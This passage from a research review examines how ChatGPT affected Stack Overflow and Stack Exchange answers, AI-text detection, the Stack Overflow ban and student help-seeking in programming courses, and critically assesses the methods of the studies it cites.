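The test was also fairly easy in other ways. The human answers had more than five upvotes and came from users with more than 1,000 reputation points, so the test shows little about beginners or people who struggle with English, the group the company worried about. When other models wrote both the references and the suspicious answers, the F1 score, which combines missed answers and false flags, fell from 97.6 to between 91 and 93. A moderator wouldn't know which model to use for the reference. The researchers also didn't test answers that a model drafted and a person partly rewrote.

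To test the detector in practice, Ma and colleagues ran it on 50,000 randomly chosen answers from the 17 months after ChatGPT's release. It flagged 146. They replaced the text of 50 of these with a notice that the content was AI-generated and submitted the edits for review. Reviewers accepted 47 of the edits, and those answers were afterwards no longer on the site. Of the three answers whose edits were rejected, two were very short and one was mostly code.

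The 94% acceptance rate doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody knew who had written the answers and the reviewers had just read that a machine had. The detector also flagged surprisingly few answers. At the test's error rate of 8 in 600, it should have flagged about 670 of 50,000 even if people had written all of them, so it evidently behaved differently on ordinary answers. Fewer false flags would be an improvement, but it may also have missed many generated answers, and the trial didn't check any of the 49,854 answers the detector let through.

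### What the ban did to contributions

A before-and-after comparison of Stack Overflow with another site measures the ban and ChatGPT's release together:

measured change = effect of the release + effect of the ban

If answers fell by 15% relative to the other site, the release might have lowered them by 20 percentage points and the ban raised them by five, or the release might have lowered them by ten and the ban by another five. The five days between the release and the ban are too short to separate the two effects, since posting took about two months to begin its steady decline. The instruction of May 2023 could have been a cleaner test because it stopped most enforcement six months after the release, but the strike began a week later.

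*Unraveling the Impact*, by Borwankar, Khern-am-nuai and colleagues, compares Stack Overflow with AskProgramming, a Reddit community, using difference-in-differences. After the ban, answers on Stack Overflow became longer, more positive and more complex relative to those on Reddit, and received more upvotes. The language of questions didn't change, but people posted fewer questions and answers. The researchers think contributors put more effort into showing what they knew once AI answers were forbidden.

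Some of these changes are small. In one check in the online appendix to *Unraveling the Impact*, based on 877,220 answers, the ban is associated with an increase of 0.37 in answer length, apparently measured in words. That difference is statistically significant in such a large sample, but too small for readers to notice. The increase in votes per answer is 0.81 in the same check and 0.40 in another. In a further check, the number of answers falls by 1.2 per person per week.

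The comparison with Reddit has the timing problem described above. The fall in questions is probably largely the same one that *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* attributes to ChatGPT's launch. Programming communities on Reddit didn't shrink after the launch, so the comparison would show this fall even without a ban.

Borwankar and colleagues therefore also looked at Italy, where ChatGPT was temporarily unavailable in spring 2023, and found similar changes in answers. This comparison avoids the overlap with ChatGPT's release, but losing access to ChatGPT is different from being forbidden to post its answers on one site. They also asked 440 people to imagine answering questions on a forum with and without a ban. On a scale from −2 to 2, participants expected to put in more effort under a ban (0.62 on average), be friendlier (0.38) and show slightly more depth (0.11). The survey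 is modest support, because people who compare the two rules side by side may easily guess which response sounds better.

Other Stack Exchange sites offer a better comparison, because ChatGPT came out on the same day for all of them but only some banned its answers. Two studies used this and reached partly opposite results:

| Study | Method | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zheng | Synthetic control | Fewer and worse | Fewer and worse, with fewer questions resolved |
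| Ma, He and colleagues | Difference-in-differences | More | A smaller share of questions answered satisfactorily in the expected time |

Wang and Zheng (2024), in *Can Banning AI-generated Content Save User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, used a weighted mix of sites without a ban to estimate what would have happened on the banning sites had they not banned generated answers. They concluded that people partly replaced the banned answers with their own, which were even worse on average, and that the poorer answers then discouraged good questions. Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, found effects only on sites outside science and technology. If that also holds for Stack Overflow, its ban made little difference to questions or answers there.

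Both studies suggest that a ban makes it harder to get a question resolved, but they disagree about whether it attracts or deters questions. This may be partly because sites chose for themselves whether to ban generated answers. A site flooded with bad ones had more reason to ban them, and might have declined even without a ban. The dates of the bans are also hard to establish. Liu had data on 170 sites but no record of which ones adopted a rule or when, and so drew no conclusion about the rules.

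Shan and Qiu (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Generative AI on Users’ Voluntary Knowledge Contribution*, studied AI use rather than the ban, again using difference-in-differences. They compared Stack Overflow users who used ChatGPT to help write answers with users who didn't. The ChatGPT users wrote almost 17% more answers a day, and their answers were easier to read and about 23% shorter, according to Alsup (2025), in *Using AI tools empowers and burdens users in online Q&A communities*. The increase in answers shrank with intensive use, which the researchers attributed to the mental effort of processing so much generated text.

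Shan and Qiu recommend moderate, responsible use over a complete ban. But their results don't address the moderators' objection, because the study measured the number, length and readability of answers and not whether they were correct. The moderators had introduced the ban because they were getting readable answers faster than they could check them.

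## The wording and quality of answers posted after ChatGPT

In 2023, words that language models overuse became more common in answers across the Stack Exchange network, even though many of its sites had rules against generated answers. The increase was large on some sites and absent on others. It is much less clear whether answers got better or worse. Votes and acceptances give mixed results, and nobody seems to have graded the correctness of answers posted before and after ChatGPT's release.

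### Fifty-six marker words

Liu counted marker words, which language models use much more often than people do, and didn't try to decide which individual answers a model had written. Liu took 56 such words, including "ensure", "crucial", "furthermore" and "delve", from studies of scientific writing and fixed the list before looking at any text from Stack Exchange.

The data cover 3.8 million answers on 170 sites from January 2019 to March 2024. They exclude Stack Overflow, which is large enough to dominate the averages. For each site and quarter, Liu calculated the share of answers that contained each word on the list, then averaged these shares.

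A few common words can account for most of the rise in an average of word frequencies. Suppose "ensure" appears in 1% of answers and "crucial" in 0.2%, for an average of 0.6%. If they rise to 1.2% and 0.3%, the average rises by a quarter, to 0.75%. "Ensure" accounts for two thirds of that increase, although its frequency grew by only a fifth while that of "crucial" grew by half.

Marker words could become more common without language models, because a site's topics and people's writing habits change. To account for this, Liu built 1,000 control lists, each replacing every marker word with a random ordinary word that had been about equally common. Matching the frequencies matters because rare words fluctuate more. If a word appears in four of 10,000 answers, its appearance in just two more is a 50% rise.

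From the second quarter of 2023, use of the marker words was about 14% above its earlier trend, and it remained so in March 2024. No control list rose by more than about 7%. If the marker words had behaved like ordinary words, they would have had about a one in a thousand chance of rising more than all 1,000 control lists. Other reasonable ways of extending the earlier trend give rises of 10% to 21%, and in each case the marker words rose more than every control list.

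The control lists can't rule out a general shift towards formal writing, so Liu also tested formal words that aren't on the marker list, such as "however" and "significant". With every site weighted equally, use of these words ended 3% to 6% below trend. With larger sites given more weight, connecting words such as "however" rose by up to 10%, so formality could explain part of the rise in marker words on those sites.

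Liu also tried selecting the words whose use had grown most. The resulting lists included "children", "marriage", "oxygen" and "egypt", which reflect what people were asking about rather than how they wrote. A list chosen in advance avoids this problem but may miss words that models favour in technical answers. It also includes words that didn't become more common here, such as "delve" and "tapestry", two of the best-known signs of machine-written text.

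### Why the rise doesn't show how many answers were generated

In 2021 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT, 5.6% of answers already contained at least one marker word. If that share had risen by 14%, it would have gone up by about 0.8 percentage points. Working out how many answers a model wrote would take one more number, the share of generated answers that contain a marker word:

share generated = rise ÷ (share with markers among generated answers − share among human answers)

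The rise would mean that about 2% of answers were generated if half of all generated answers contained one, and more than 5% if only a fifth did. Nobody knows what share of the generated answers people post contain one, because people can ask a model for a casual style or rewrite its output.

People may also pick up the words from reading chatbot answers. Liu followed 9,573 people who answered questions regularly before and after ChatGPT's release. Their use of marker words rose more on sites with a lot of code, though this was clear on only one of two measures. Part of the change therefore seems to come from established contributors, but they could have pasted in generated text, revised it or absorbed its vocabulary.

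An early attempt to count generated answers directly was also inconclusive. In the 2023 working paper *The Consequences of Generative AI for UGC and Online Community Engagement*, Burtch, Lee and Chen ran a detector on Stack Overflow answers from the days around ChatGPT's release. It flagged 1% to 2% of answers before the release and 3.5% soon after. The share fell on the day of the ban and then seemed to rise again.

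The flags from before ChatGPT's release were almost all mistakes. If the detector kept making mistakes at the same rate, people had written between 30% and 60% of the answers it flagged afterwards. The detector also ran at a very strict setting and probably missed many generated answers, so the increase of about two percentage points isn't an estimate of the total.

### Little change where people edit their answers

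Liu had planned to explain the differences between sites by how much code their questions contain. The amount of code did predict where marker words rose, but it was correlated with other features of the sites, so Liu compared 15 features. The best predictor, which Liu hadn't planned to test, was the share of answers edited within 30 days of posting, measured before ChatGPT's release. It explained 17% to 18% of the variation between sites, and no other feature explained more than 4%.

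| Sites | Change compared with control words | Change compared with the group's own trend |
|---|---|---|
| Least edited third | +29% | +54% |
| Middle third | +8% | +6% |
| Most edited third | 0% | +1% |

The first column gives more weight to sites with more answers, while the second weights every site equally, so small sites with large increases affect it more. The 29% figure has a confidence interval of roughly 17% to 46%.

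Marker words rose mostly on technical sites with little editing. They rose by about 28% on sites with more code and less editing than the median, but by only 1% on sites with a lot of both. The biggest increases were on small sites such as those for the online-shop software Magento and the cryptocurrency Monero. Marker words did not increase on Skeptics or Role-playing Games, where users edited more than half of all answers within a month.

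Testing many features makes a lucky find more likely. With 15 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95¹⁵ = 0.54

The result for editing holds after a correction for this. Liu also split the sites into random halves 500 times. Editing was the best predictor in the first half in 97% of the splits, and in nearly all of those it also predicted the rise in the second half. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but all of these sites belong to one network, and Liu says other researchers need to repeat the test elsewhere.

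Much of the result also depends on the word "ensure". Without it, the rise across the network falls from 14% to 10%, the estimated gap between the least and most edited sites shrinks by about a third, and editing explains 6% of the variation instead of 18%. This is a little worrying, since people naturally write phrases like "ensure that the service is running" in technical answers.

Still, other words show the same pattern. Of the 15 marker words common enough to test separately, 14 rose less on heavily edited sites, and the difference was significant for 12. On the least edited third of sites, the share of answers with "crucial" nearly doubled. The most edited third of sites showed no change on average across the words, but some words rose there by up to a third.

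### Why editing might matter

The pattern is even stronger among answers that nobody ever edited, which suggests that it isn't caused by editors removing the telltale words. On a typical site, authors edit 27% of their own answers within 30 days, while other users edit only 6%. Once Liu took the authors' own editing into account, editing by others predicted very little. This is evidence against the idea that people avoid posting generated text where others will correct it, but it doesn't rule it out, since authors often edit an answer in response to criticism in a comment.

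Three explanations remain:

- **Authors who revise their answers may use models less.** Someone who returns to an answer to improve it probably cares about writing it. This fits the importance of the authors' own edits, but Liu had no data on who used a model.
- **The sites may differ in other ways.** Many of the least edited ones are small forums for a particular product, where people write an answer once to solve a specific problem. Generated answers may have been more useful there, and users may have minded them less. Differences in code, size and answer length don't explain the pattern, but Liu couldn't measure usefulness or tolerance.
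- **Heavily edited sites may have deleted more generated answers.** Liu compared copies of the data from September 2023 and April 2024 and found that only 4,663 of 3.55 million answers had disappeared in between. On sites with a lot of code, the deleted answers from after the release had nearly twice as many marker words as those that stayed, so moderators probably did catch some generated ones. But there were too few to matter, and deletions increased less on heavily edited sites, which is the opposite of what this explanation needs.

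The data don't show most deletions from before September 2023. Gaps in post numbering give a rough idea of how many there were, and they don't suggest that heavily edited sites deleted more. The first two explanations are therefore more likely, and both could be true.

A change in who was posting seems a less likely explanation. The number of answers roughly halved on the typical site in the least edited third, a larger drop than elsewhere, but changes in the share written by newcomers weren't related to editing. The pattern also appears among newcomers and established authors separately.

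### Longer answers look more alike

If many people used the same model, their answers might also start to resemble each other. Liu and Shu (2026) tested this on 575,000 answers from eight Stack Exchange sites in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*. Like Da Silva and colleagues, they converted each answer into a list of numbers with a program, then calculated the average cosine similarity between pairs.

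Similarity between answers jumped after November 2022 on Super User, a site about computers, and on Unix & Linux, which at first suggested that answers were converging. But answers had also become longer, from 103 to 109 words on average on Super User and from 95 to 110 on Unix & Linux.

To test whether length affected similarity, Liu and Shu cut long answers down to their first ten words. Average similarity was 0.902 for these fragments and 0.955 for the full answers. This is probably because the program averages over all the words in a text, which brings longer texts closer to a common average, just as the average of 100 dice rolls is usually closer to 3.5 than the average of ten.

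They then replaced every answer with a random one of nearly the same length from any of the sites and any year. This kept only the originals' length, yet similarity jumped by slightly more than in the real data. Once they accounted for length, they found no sign that answers on the technical sites had become more alike. The increase in marker words still stands, because Liu counted individual words rather than using this method.

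Answers on Stack Overflow also grew longer. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) reports that they averaged about 20.5 lines before ChatGPT's release and 22 lines six months later, an increase of 7%. Questions grew by 11.5% over the same period, so answerers may have had more to respond to. Pasted ChatGPT answers are a less likely cause, since Shan and Qiu found in *Examining the Impact of Generative AI on Users’ Voluntary Knowledge Contribution* that ChatGPT users wrote shorter answers.

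There is less evidence on tone. *Unraveling the Impact* found more positive wording after the ban, but positive wording isn't the same as politeness, and neither makes an answer correct.

### More downvotes, or just newer answers?

The 2023 working paper by Burtch and colleagues is the main evidence that answers on Stack Overflow got worse. As with questions, they compared answers from October 2022 to March 2023 with those from a year earlier. They measured how often downvotes outnumbered upvotes among answers with at least one vote, rather than comparing average scores, because fewer visitors cast fewer votes.

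The chance of a negative score rose by about two percentage points on average after ChatGPT's release, and by about ten points by the end of the fourth month. It rose most for subjects such as Microsoft Azure, Docker and Excel, which had lost few questions, and generally did not rise for Python and JavaScript, which had lost many.

Burtch and colleagues think both patterns have the same cause. People stopped asking on the site about subjects ChatGPT handled well but kept asking about those it handled badly, and other users replied with its bad answers. This is plausible, and it would mean that generated answers did the most harm on the subjects where people still needed the site.

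The figure of ten points is doubtful, though, because a score is a running total, which is why Kim and colleagues decided against using votes. An answer that gets a downvote on its first day and three upvotes from search visitors over the following year has a score of −1 in the first week and +2 a year later. Burtch and colleagues seem to have used the scores as they stood when they downloaded the data. By then, answers from March 2022 had had at least a year to recover from early downvotes, while those from March 2023 had had much less time. Users and moderators had also had less time to delete bad answers from March 2023.

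Negative scores would therefore become more common towards the end of the data even if the answers were as good as before, and the increase was largest there. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that votes stayed stable, avoided this problem by counting only the votes each post received in its first five weeks.

*Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* found that average answer scores fell by about 40% between May 2021 and May 2023, but the fall began well before ChatGPT, and the study found no consistent effect of its release. Some of the fall is probably because the later answers had had less time to collect votes.

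Burtch and colleagues also compared answers to the same question. Questions whose answers all came in the same period add nothing to this comparison, so the result depends on questions that were still getting answers months or years later. These may attract more careless answers than new questions do.

### Votes when the voters are leaving

Even votes from a fixed period depend on who is still there to vote. Suppose 80 occasional users and 20 regulars vote on a set of answers. One in ten votes by occasional users is a downvote, compared with half of those by regulars. The share of downvotes is

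(80 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.50) ÷ 100 = 18%

Now half of the occasional users leave:

(40 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.50) ÷ 60 = 23%

If lenient regulars leave a site, downvotes can become more common even though the answers are no worse. If strict regulars leave, the answers can seem to improve when they haven't. Stable votes are therefore weak evidence of stable quality, because answers could have got worse while the strictest voters were leaving.

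The meaning of a downvote may also have changed after the ban, because some users may have downvoted answers that looked generated, whether or not they were wrong. People may also upvote a well-written wrong answer because they miss the error, as programmers often did in the Purdue experiment.

Votes can still show how the remaining users react to the remaining answers, which matters on a site that ranks answers by score. Comparing votes by the same people before and after ChatGPT's release would reveal more, but the public data don't identify the voters.

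### Which answers people accepted

Only the asker can accept an answer, so acceptance doesn't depend on how many other readers have left. Kim and colleagues found that when ChatGPT was released, the share of accepted answers rose by about 2.3 percentage points for users who had mainly answered questions ("producers"). It fell by 2 points for users who had mainly asked them ("consumers"), and then kept falling.

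Consumers' answers also became more like ChatGPT's. Kim and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer 54,575 of the site's questions and measured how similar its answers were to the posted ones. Similarity rose by 0.018 for consumers at the release but hardly changed for experienced answerers, who may have been more likely to respect the ban.

Kim and colleagues found that neither harder questions nor more competition from other answers explained the drop. They suggest that the answers contained more mistakes, or that askers increasingly preferred established users. The results are group averages, so they don't show that less experienced people posted ChatGPT's answers, or that askers passed over the answers most like ChatGPT's. The increase in similarity is also small, and longer answers could account for some of it, given what Liu and Shu found.

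Shin and Son compared generated and human answers on the Korean site Naver Knowledge iN. Their detector flagged 75,558 of 1.46 million answers, about 5%, as generated, with rapid growth from 2023. They found no clear difference in upvotes, downvotes or how often askers selected the answer, and comments under the flagged answers were more positive. The detector wrongly flags just under 1% of human answers, so up to about a fifth of the flagged answers may have been human, which would make any real difference look smaller.

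People who posted generated answers on Naver were also more likely to have an expert badge, which users earn partly by having their answers selected, so their answers should have done better than average. They did no better, which could mean that the generated text was slightly worse than what these people would have written themselves, but Shin and Son's comparison can't show this.

Li and Kim (2025), in *Impacts of generative AI on user contributions*, found that the total number of answers on a programming site rose after ChatGPT's release, but people wrote fewer high-quality ones, especially the most active contributors. The share of high-quality answers must therefore have fallen, which could happen without anyone posting worse answers if good contributors wrote less and others wrote more. One reason Li and Kim give is that questions seemed more sophisticated to users.

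The rise in the total number of answers is surprising, because other studies found a sharp fall on Stack Overflow. Li and Kim looked at the short-term effect, and a burst of AI-generated answers in the first weeks could explain the difference.

### Nobody has measured correctness

Votes and acceptances don't show whether answers became less accurate, and no study appears to have had experts grade answers from both before and after 2022. Human answers were far from perfect before ChatGPT. *Towards Better Answers* (2024) cites earlier research which found that 58.4% of outdated Stack Overflow answers were already obsolete when posted. A few wrong generated answers in 2023 would therefore not prove that the site had got worse.

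Liu proposes grading the accuracy of answers from 2023 on the least and most edited sites, and recording how often someone later corrected the wrong ones. This would show whether answers were less accurate where marker words had increased. Because sites with little editing may always have had more errors, graders would also need answers from before ChatGPT, with the dates hidden, to find out whether accuracy had changed.

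The work involved may be the main reason why nobody has done this. Suppose 84% of answers were good before the release, the rate that Xu and colleagues found for accepted answers, and 79% were good afterwards. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need this many answers from each period:

7.84 × (0.84 × 0.16 + 0.79 × 0.21) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 940

Hasan and colleagues spent 140 hours analysing 200 questions, or 42 minutes each. At that speed, one person would need about 1,300 hours to grade both sets, and having a second person grade them too would double that. Comparing lightly edited sites with heavily edited ones would require even more answers. The results would cover only answers still on the sites, so they would miss any wrong ones that moderators had deleted.

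## Chatbots and discussion among students in courses

Course forums seem to have declined much as Stack Overflow did, though there is far less evidence. In two large programming courses, forum activity per student fell by more than 60%. Students at several universities also said in interviews that they and their classmates ask each other for help less often. Trials have had mixed results on whether students learn less.

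A student who asks a classmate about a bug may get an answer, learn from it and get to know someone on the course. A chatbot can often supply the answer, since GPT-4 scored about 66% on university course questions. It may also help the student learn, but it can't replace contact with other learners.

### An assistant that gives hints

CS50, Harvard's introductory computer science course, has several hundred students on campus and a free online version with more than five million registrations. Online students who get stuck can often get help only from each other. In summer 2023 the course introduced an assistant called the CS50 Duck, named for programmers' habit of explaining a bug aloud to a rubber duck.

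*Teaching CS50 with AI* (Liu, Zenke and colleagues, 2024) describes how the CS50 chatbot works. A student's question goes to the course's server, which removes personal details and adds instructions for GPT-4 to behave like a teaching assistant. For questions on the course forum, the server also searches 30-second segments of the lecture captions and adds the most relevant ones. GPT-4 then writes the reply. Staff can endorse, correct or delete its replies on the forum.

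Each student has ten "hearts". Each question uses one, and the student regains one every three minutes. The limit saves money and is meant to make students think before they ask. CS50 considers it dishonest to use other AI tools for code or answers, unless a course allows it.

The duck is instructed not to give full answers to assignments, but it still supplies a lot of code. Malan, Liu and Zhao (2025), in *CS50 Educator Workshop*, found code in 22% of the duck's replies and 48% of its conversations. The share of conversations with code was 44% under GPT-4 and 56% under its successor, GPT-4o. A block of code can be a one-line example, so these figures don't measure how often the duck gave away a solution. About 60% of the time, teaching staff preferred versions that had been given examples of good tutoring.

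By 2025, 317,000 people had sent the duck 15 million prompts, an average of about 47 each. In a survey at the end of autumn 2023, 78% of the on-campus students who responded said they used the course's AI tools frequently or constantly, and 86% liked or loved them. The survey wasn't anonymous, which may have made the responses more favorable. The paper doesn't test how much students learned.

### Fewer posts on course forums

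In autumn 2022, CS50 students asked an average of 0.89 questions each on Ed, the course's forum. A year later the average was 0.28, a drop of 69%. Most of the first semester came before ChatGPT's release, so 0.89 is a fairly good baseline.

The drop is harder to explain than the course's slides suggest. Malan and colleagues label the two figures "without AI" and "with AI", but leave out summer 2023, when the 70 or so students already had the duck and asked 1.1 questions each. That figure doesn't fit the idea that the duck alone caused the drop, although the summer students may have been unusually talkative and the assistant wasn't fully in place until the autumn. By autumn 2023, students had also had nearly a year to get used to ChatGPT, and some probably used it despite the rule.

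The questions students still posted on the forum may have been harder. In the summer, a staff member judged 52 of the duck's 64 forum answers correct. In the autumn, staff endorsed only 70 of 180. Liu, Zenke and colleagues conjecture that students were asking the duck in private first and bringing only the difficult questions to the forum, which would resemble what happened on Stack Overflow. Staff may also not have got round to endorsing some correct answers.

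Attendance at office hours, when students can get help from staff in person, fell from 51% to 30% of the available hours, according to the slides. Malan and colleagues don't say which semesters they compared or how they calculated the percentages. One advantage of the duck, according to a student quoted by the Harvard Independent, was that it was always available, while a visit to office hours might bring only ten minutes of help.

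A second course has figures for six semesters. Ellis, Farghally and colleagues (2026), in *Demystify, Use, Reflect, Assess (DURA)*, report enrolment, posts on the forum Piazza and office-hours visits for a programming course at Virginia Tech. Dividing the totals by enrolment gives these rates:

| Semester | Students | Piazza posts per student | Office-hours visits per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 433 | 1.93 | No data |
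| Autumn 2023 | 619 | 2.00 | No data |
| Spring 2024 | 571 | 1.73 | 4.7 |
| Autumn 2024 | 597 | 0.92 | 4.3 |
| Spring 2025 | 480 | 0.70 | 2.4 |
| Autumn 2025 | 442 | 0.76 | 3.1 |

Posts per student fell by 62% between autumn 2023 and autumn 2025. Stack Overflow's steady decline began two months after ChatGPT's release, but posting in the course held up for about a year and a half and then nearly halved in a single semester. Office-hours visits dropped a semester later. Students may have waited until chatbots were better, or until using them had become normal, but a change in teaching staff or assignments could also have caused the sudden drop. Ellis and colleagues don't claim to know the cause, because the figures begin after ChatGPT's release and there is no comparison course.

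In autumn 2025 the course began to allow language models, but students had to state how they had used them. Supervised tests rose from 35% to 55% of the grade. Students made 1,350 visits to office hours that semester, about 290 more than they would have made at the previous semester's rate. This 27% rise in visits per student may not mean that openness about AI brings students back, because students now had to come to office hours to look through a marked test. There were two tests, so a third of the students coming to review each one would account for the extra visits.

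The forum hardly recovered. Students wrote 334 posts in each semester of 2025, so the small rise in posts per student comes entirely from lower enrolment.

Students did rate the instructors as more caring, at 5.3 out of 6, up from 4.7 a year earlier. In written reflections, they mostly advised future students to go to office hours and talk to the teaching assistants. But the teaching assistants graded those reflections, and fewer than half of the class let the researchers use theirs.

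*Oversight in Action* (2024) reports a similar result at Berkeley, where forum posts fell and students finished homework faster after a large programming course introduced a GPT-4 assistant called 61A Bot. The paper also cites earlier research in which students who posted questions did better than those who didn't, and in which a busy forum helped students feel that they belonged. Keen students probably post more anyway, so their better performance doesn't prove that posting improves grades.

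A course forum can stay in use when the chatbot answers in public. *AI Meets Mathematics Education* (2026) describes a large mathematics class in which a model replied to questions on the course forum and instructors checked the replies. By late November 2025, 154 students had asked 569 questions, an average of 3.7 each. The average excludes students who never posted, and without a count from an earlier year, we can't tell whether forum use grew or shrank. But classmates could read the answers, which they can't do when a student asks a chatbot privately. Some replies were correct but too complicated, or answered a different question than the student meant.

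Chatbots don't draw people away from every forum. Ibrahim and Zaki found no fall in requests for information on Reddit. Course forums may be more likely to lose users because many of their questions are about set exercises, and because the group disbands at the end of the semester.

### What students told interviewers

Forum counts miss most conversations between students, which take place in person or in private chats. Between June and October 2024, Hou, Man and colleagues interviewed 17 computing undergraduates at seven North American research universities about these conversations for *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025). Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes. Eight of the students used generative AI daily, seven used it occasionally, and two didn't use it.

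Thirteen of the 17 students described AI coming between the person asking for help and the person giving it. One said of classmates' questions, "I would ChatGPT it and give it back", and was embarrassed when they were grateful. Another had never used ChatGPT, but her friends kept sending her code it had written when she asked them for a hint. A first-year student said that people who admit they are struggling are now told to ask ChatGPT.

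In the first two cases the student still gets an answer and talks to someone, but may not hear a classmate explain how they solved the problem. One student compared programming to handwriting, saying that friends each have their own style, whereas AI only writes in Times New Roman.

Eleven students had noticed effects on their community, such as more isolation. One said that every class used to have a busy Discord channel for homework questions, and that newer classes still had one but hardly anybody wrote in it. Another had stopped reading Slack and Piazza after starting to use ChatGPT more. Counts of posts don't include readers like this student, who may learn from other people's questions without asking any.

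Some students saw benefits in the change. One liked that asking ChatGPT didn't require being polite or judging whether someone was in a hurry. Another used to spend whole evenings stuck on a problem and now had more time for the programming they enjoyed. Without being asked, seven students brought up shame or stigma about using AI, and some avoided it in class even when the teacher allowed it.

Seventeen interviews can show that something happens and how it feels, but not how common it is or what caused it. Hou and colleagues call the changes anecdotal and say other researchers need to confirm them. They are less careful in their discussion, where they write that students "unanimously" saw contact with peers decline, although their own counts are 13 and 11 out of 17.

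Relying on students' memories is another problem. The three first-year students had probably never studied at university without ChatGPT, so they had no earlier experience to compare. Many of the older students would have started during or soon after the pandemic, when more of student life took place online. A Discord channel could have gone quiet partly because students were meeting in person again.

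### GPT-4 for 3,581 online students

A randomised trial can separate the effect of a chatbot from changes like these. Nie, Chandak and colleagues (2024), in *The GPT Surprise*, ran one in spring 2023 in Code in Place, a free online programming course from Stanford (this Nie is not the one who led the UQ study). They randomly divided the 5,831 students who were still active after the first week. In the fourth week, 3,581 of them got an email about a GPT-4 chat and a button for it on the course's home page, while the other 2,250 got neither.

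The chat had instructions not to give solutions, and students first saw a short text on the benefits and risks of language models. Only 510 students, or 14.2%, used the chat before the optional exam nine days later. Most of these students asked about concepts or the programming language, and only 1% to 4% of conversations were attempts to get homework answers.

Nie, Chandak and colleagues expected a new feature to make students more active, as others had in the same course. The opposite happened:

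| | Offered GPT-4 | Not offered | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the exam | 44.1% | 48.4% | −4.3 |
| Average score of those who took it | 87.0 | 86.1 | +0.9 |

The 95% confidence interval for the change in exam-taking runs from −6.9 to −1.7 points, and the result remains significant after a correction for the study's 15 tests. Completion of the sixth week's homework fell by a similar 4.6 points. Attendance at that week's live class, the closest measure of contact with other people, fell by about three points, but this drop was not significant after the correction.

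Among students offered the GPT-4 chat, 62.4% of those who used it took the exam, compared with 41.1% of those who did not. The users had already attended more classes before the trial began, so they were probably keener anyway. Without randomisation, it would be easy to conclude from this gap that chatting with GPT-4 encourages students, which is the opposite of what the study found.

### The effect of an offer and the effect of use

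The trial randomised the offer, and students decided for themselves whether to use the chat. A small invented example shows why this matters. Two groups of 100 students take a test, and one group gets the offer of a chatbot. In each group, 20 students are keen and would use it if they could. They score 80 without it and 85 with it. The other 80 wouldn't use it and score 60 either way. The group averages are

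with the offer: (20 × 85 + 80 × 60) ÷ 100 = 65

without the offer: (20 × 80 + 80 × 60) ÷ 100 = 64

The effect of the offer is 1 point. Since only a fifth of the students used the chatbot, the effect of use is

1 ÷ 0.20 = 5 points

which is the true benefit for the keen students. Comparing users with non-users in the first group would give 85 − 60 = 25 points, five times too much.

The division gives the correct benefit only if the offer doesn't affect students who don't use the chatbot. Suppose the email discourages the other 80 students, and each scores 59 instead of 60. The average with the offer is then 64.2, the effect of the offer is 0.2, and the calculation gives a benefit of 1 point for users, although the real benefit is still 5.

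Something like this seems to have happened in Code in Place. If the whole drop in exam participation had come from the students who used the chat, their participation would have fallen by

4.3 ÷ 0.142 = 30 percentage points

Of the students who opened the chat, 62.4% took the exam. If the offer had discouraged only these students, about 93% of them would have taken the exam without the chat, and even at the cautious end of the confidence interval, 74% would have. Fewer than half of all students in the course took the exam, so it is more likely that the offer also discouraged some students who never opened the chat.

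Nie, Chandak and colleagues estimate that using GPT-4 raised users' exam scores by 6.86 points. The 90% confidence interval is 0.3 to 14.1, and the estimate is not significant after the correction, so "Increased Adopters' Exam Performances" in the paper's title is too strong. More than half of the students didn't take the exam, so the estimate also relies on a model to fill in their scores. By the same method, the effect of the offer was 0.67 points, and dividing that by 14.2% gives 4.7, not 6.86. The researchers' alternative estimate, which uses only the students who took the exam, is 4.49 points.

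Both estimates assume that the offer affected scores only through use of the chat, which is doubtful if the email also changed who turned up. If the email mainly discouraged weaker students, the average score of those who remained would rise even if nobody had learned more.

The reason the offer discouraged people is unknown. One suggestion is that it made students worry about whether programmers would still find jobs. This is consistent with the drop being largest among people aged 23 to 40 and those with a little coding experience. The researchers also point out that, among students with the offer, those who wanted a programming job took the exam slightly less often than the rest (43.4% against 44.7%). But this isn't evidence of the offer's effect, because the same gap may have existed in the group without it. Other students may have distrusted AI, or left the course to learn from ChatGPT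 directly.

The result was reversed in the countries with the lowest scores on the United Nations' Human Development Index, where 42.3% of students with the offer took the exam, compared with 27.5% of those without it. The abstract reports this as a finding, but the result covers only 180 students and was not significant after the correction. The gap is equal to about 16 extra students taking the exam, and only 16 students in that group had used GPT-4. Use of the chat could therefore explain the gap only if all 16 took the exam because of it.

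### Learning without the chatbot

Other trials test what students can do later without AI. Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford reviewed them in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) for the AI Hub for Education. Of the 1,686 papers in the hub's collection, 52 (about 3%) gave strong evidence of cause and effect. Among the 868 newest papers, 201 used an experiment or a similar design, but only 32 met the review's standard. A language model did the first round of sorting and may have wrongly excluded some papers.

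Forty-two of the 52 papers are about tools for students, mostly outside ordinary schools. Only five report studies conducted in American schools, all published since October 2025. Meta-analyses pool more results but may be weaker evidence. *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) reports on another review, which found serious flaws in the meta-analyses that rate AI highly.

Students seem to learn less when AI does the work for them. In one trial in the Stanford review, Brazilian undergraduates finished a presentation faster with AI but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. In another, Canadian beginners who had AI write complete programs did well on the task but understood little of the code. Students sometimes notice this. After a data course that allowed ChatGPT in quizzes, one wrote, "I feel like I didn't learn as much as I wanted", according to *A Tutorial on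 Teaching Data Analytics with Generative AI* (2024).

Rismanchian and colleagues found the same pattern on a large mathematics platform by comparing two kinds of exercise. Students can easily paste a text problem into a chatbot, but a graph problem takes more effort. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time practising text problems relative to graph problems. They also did relatively worse on text problems in supervised tests, where cheating was harder. A weaker year group can't explain this, since it would have done worse on both kinds.

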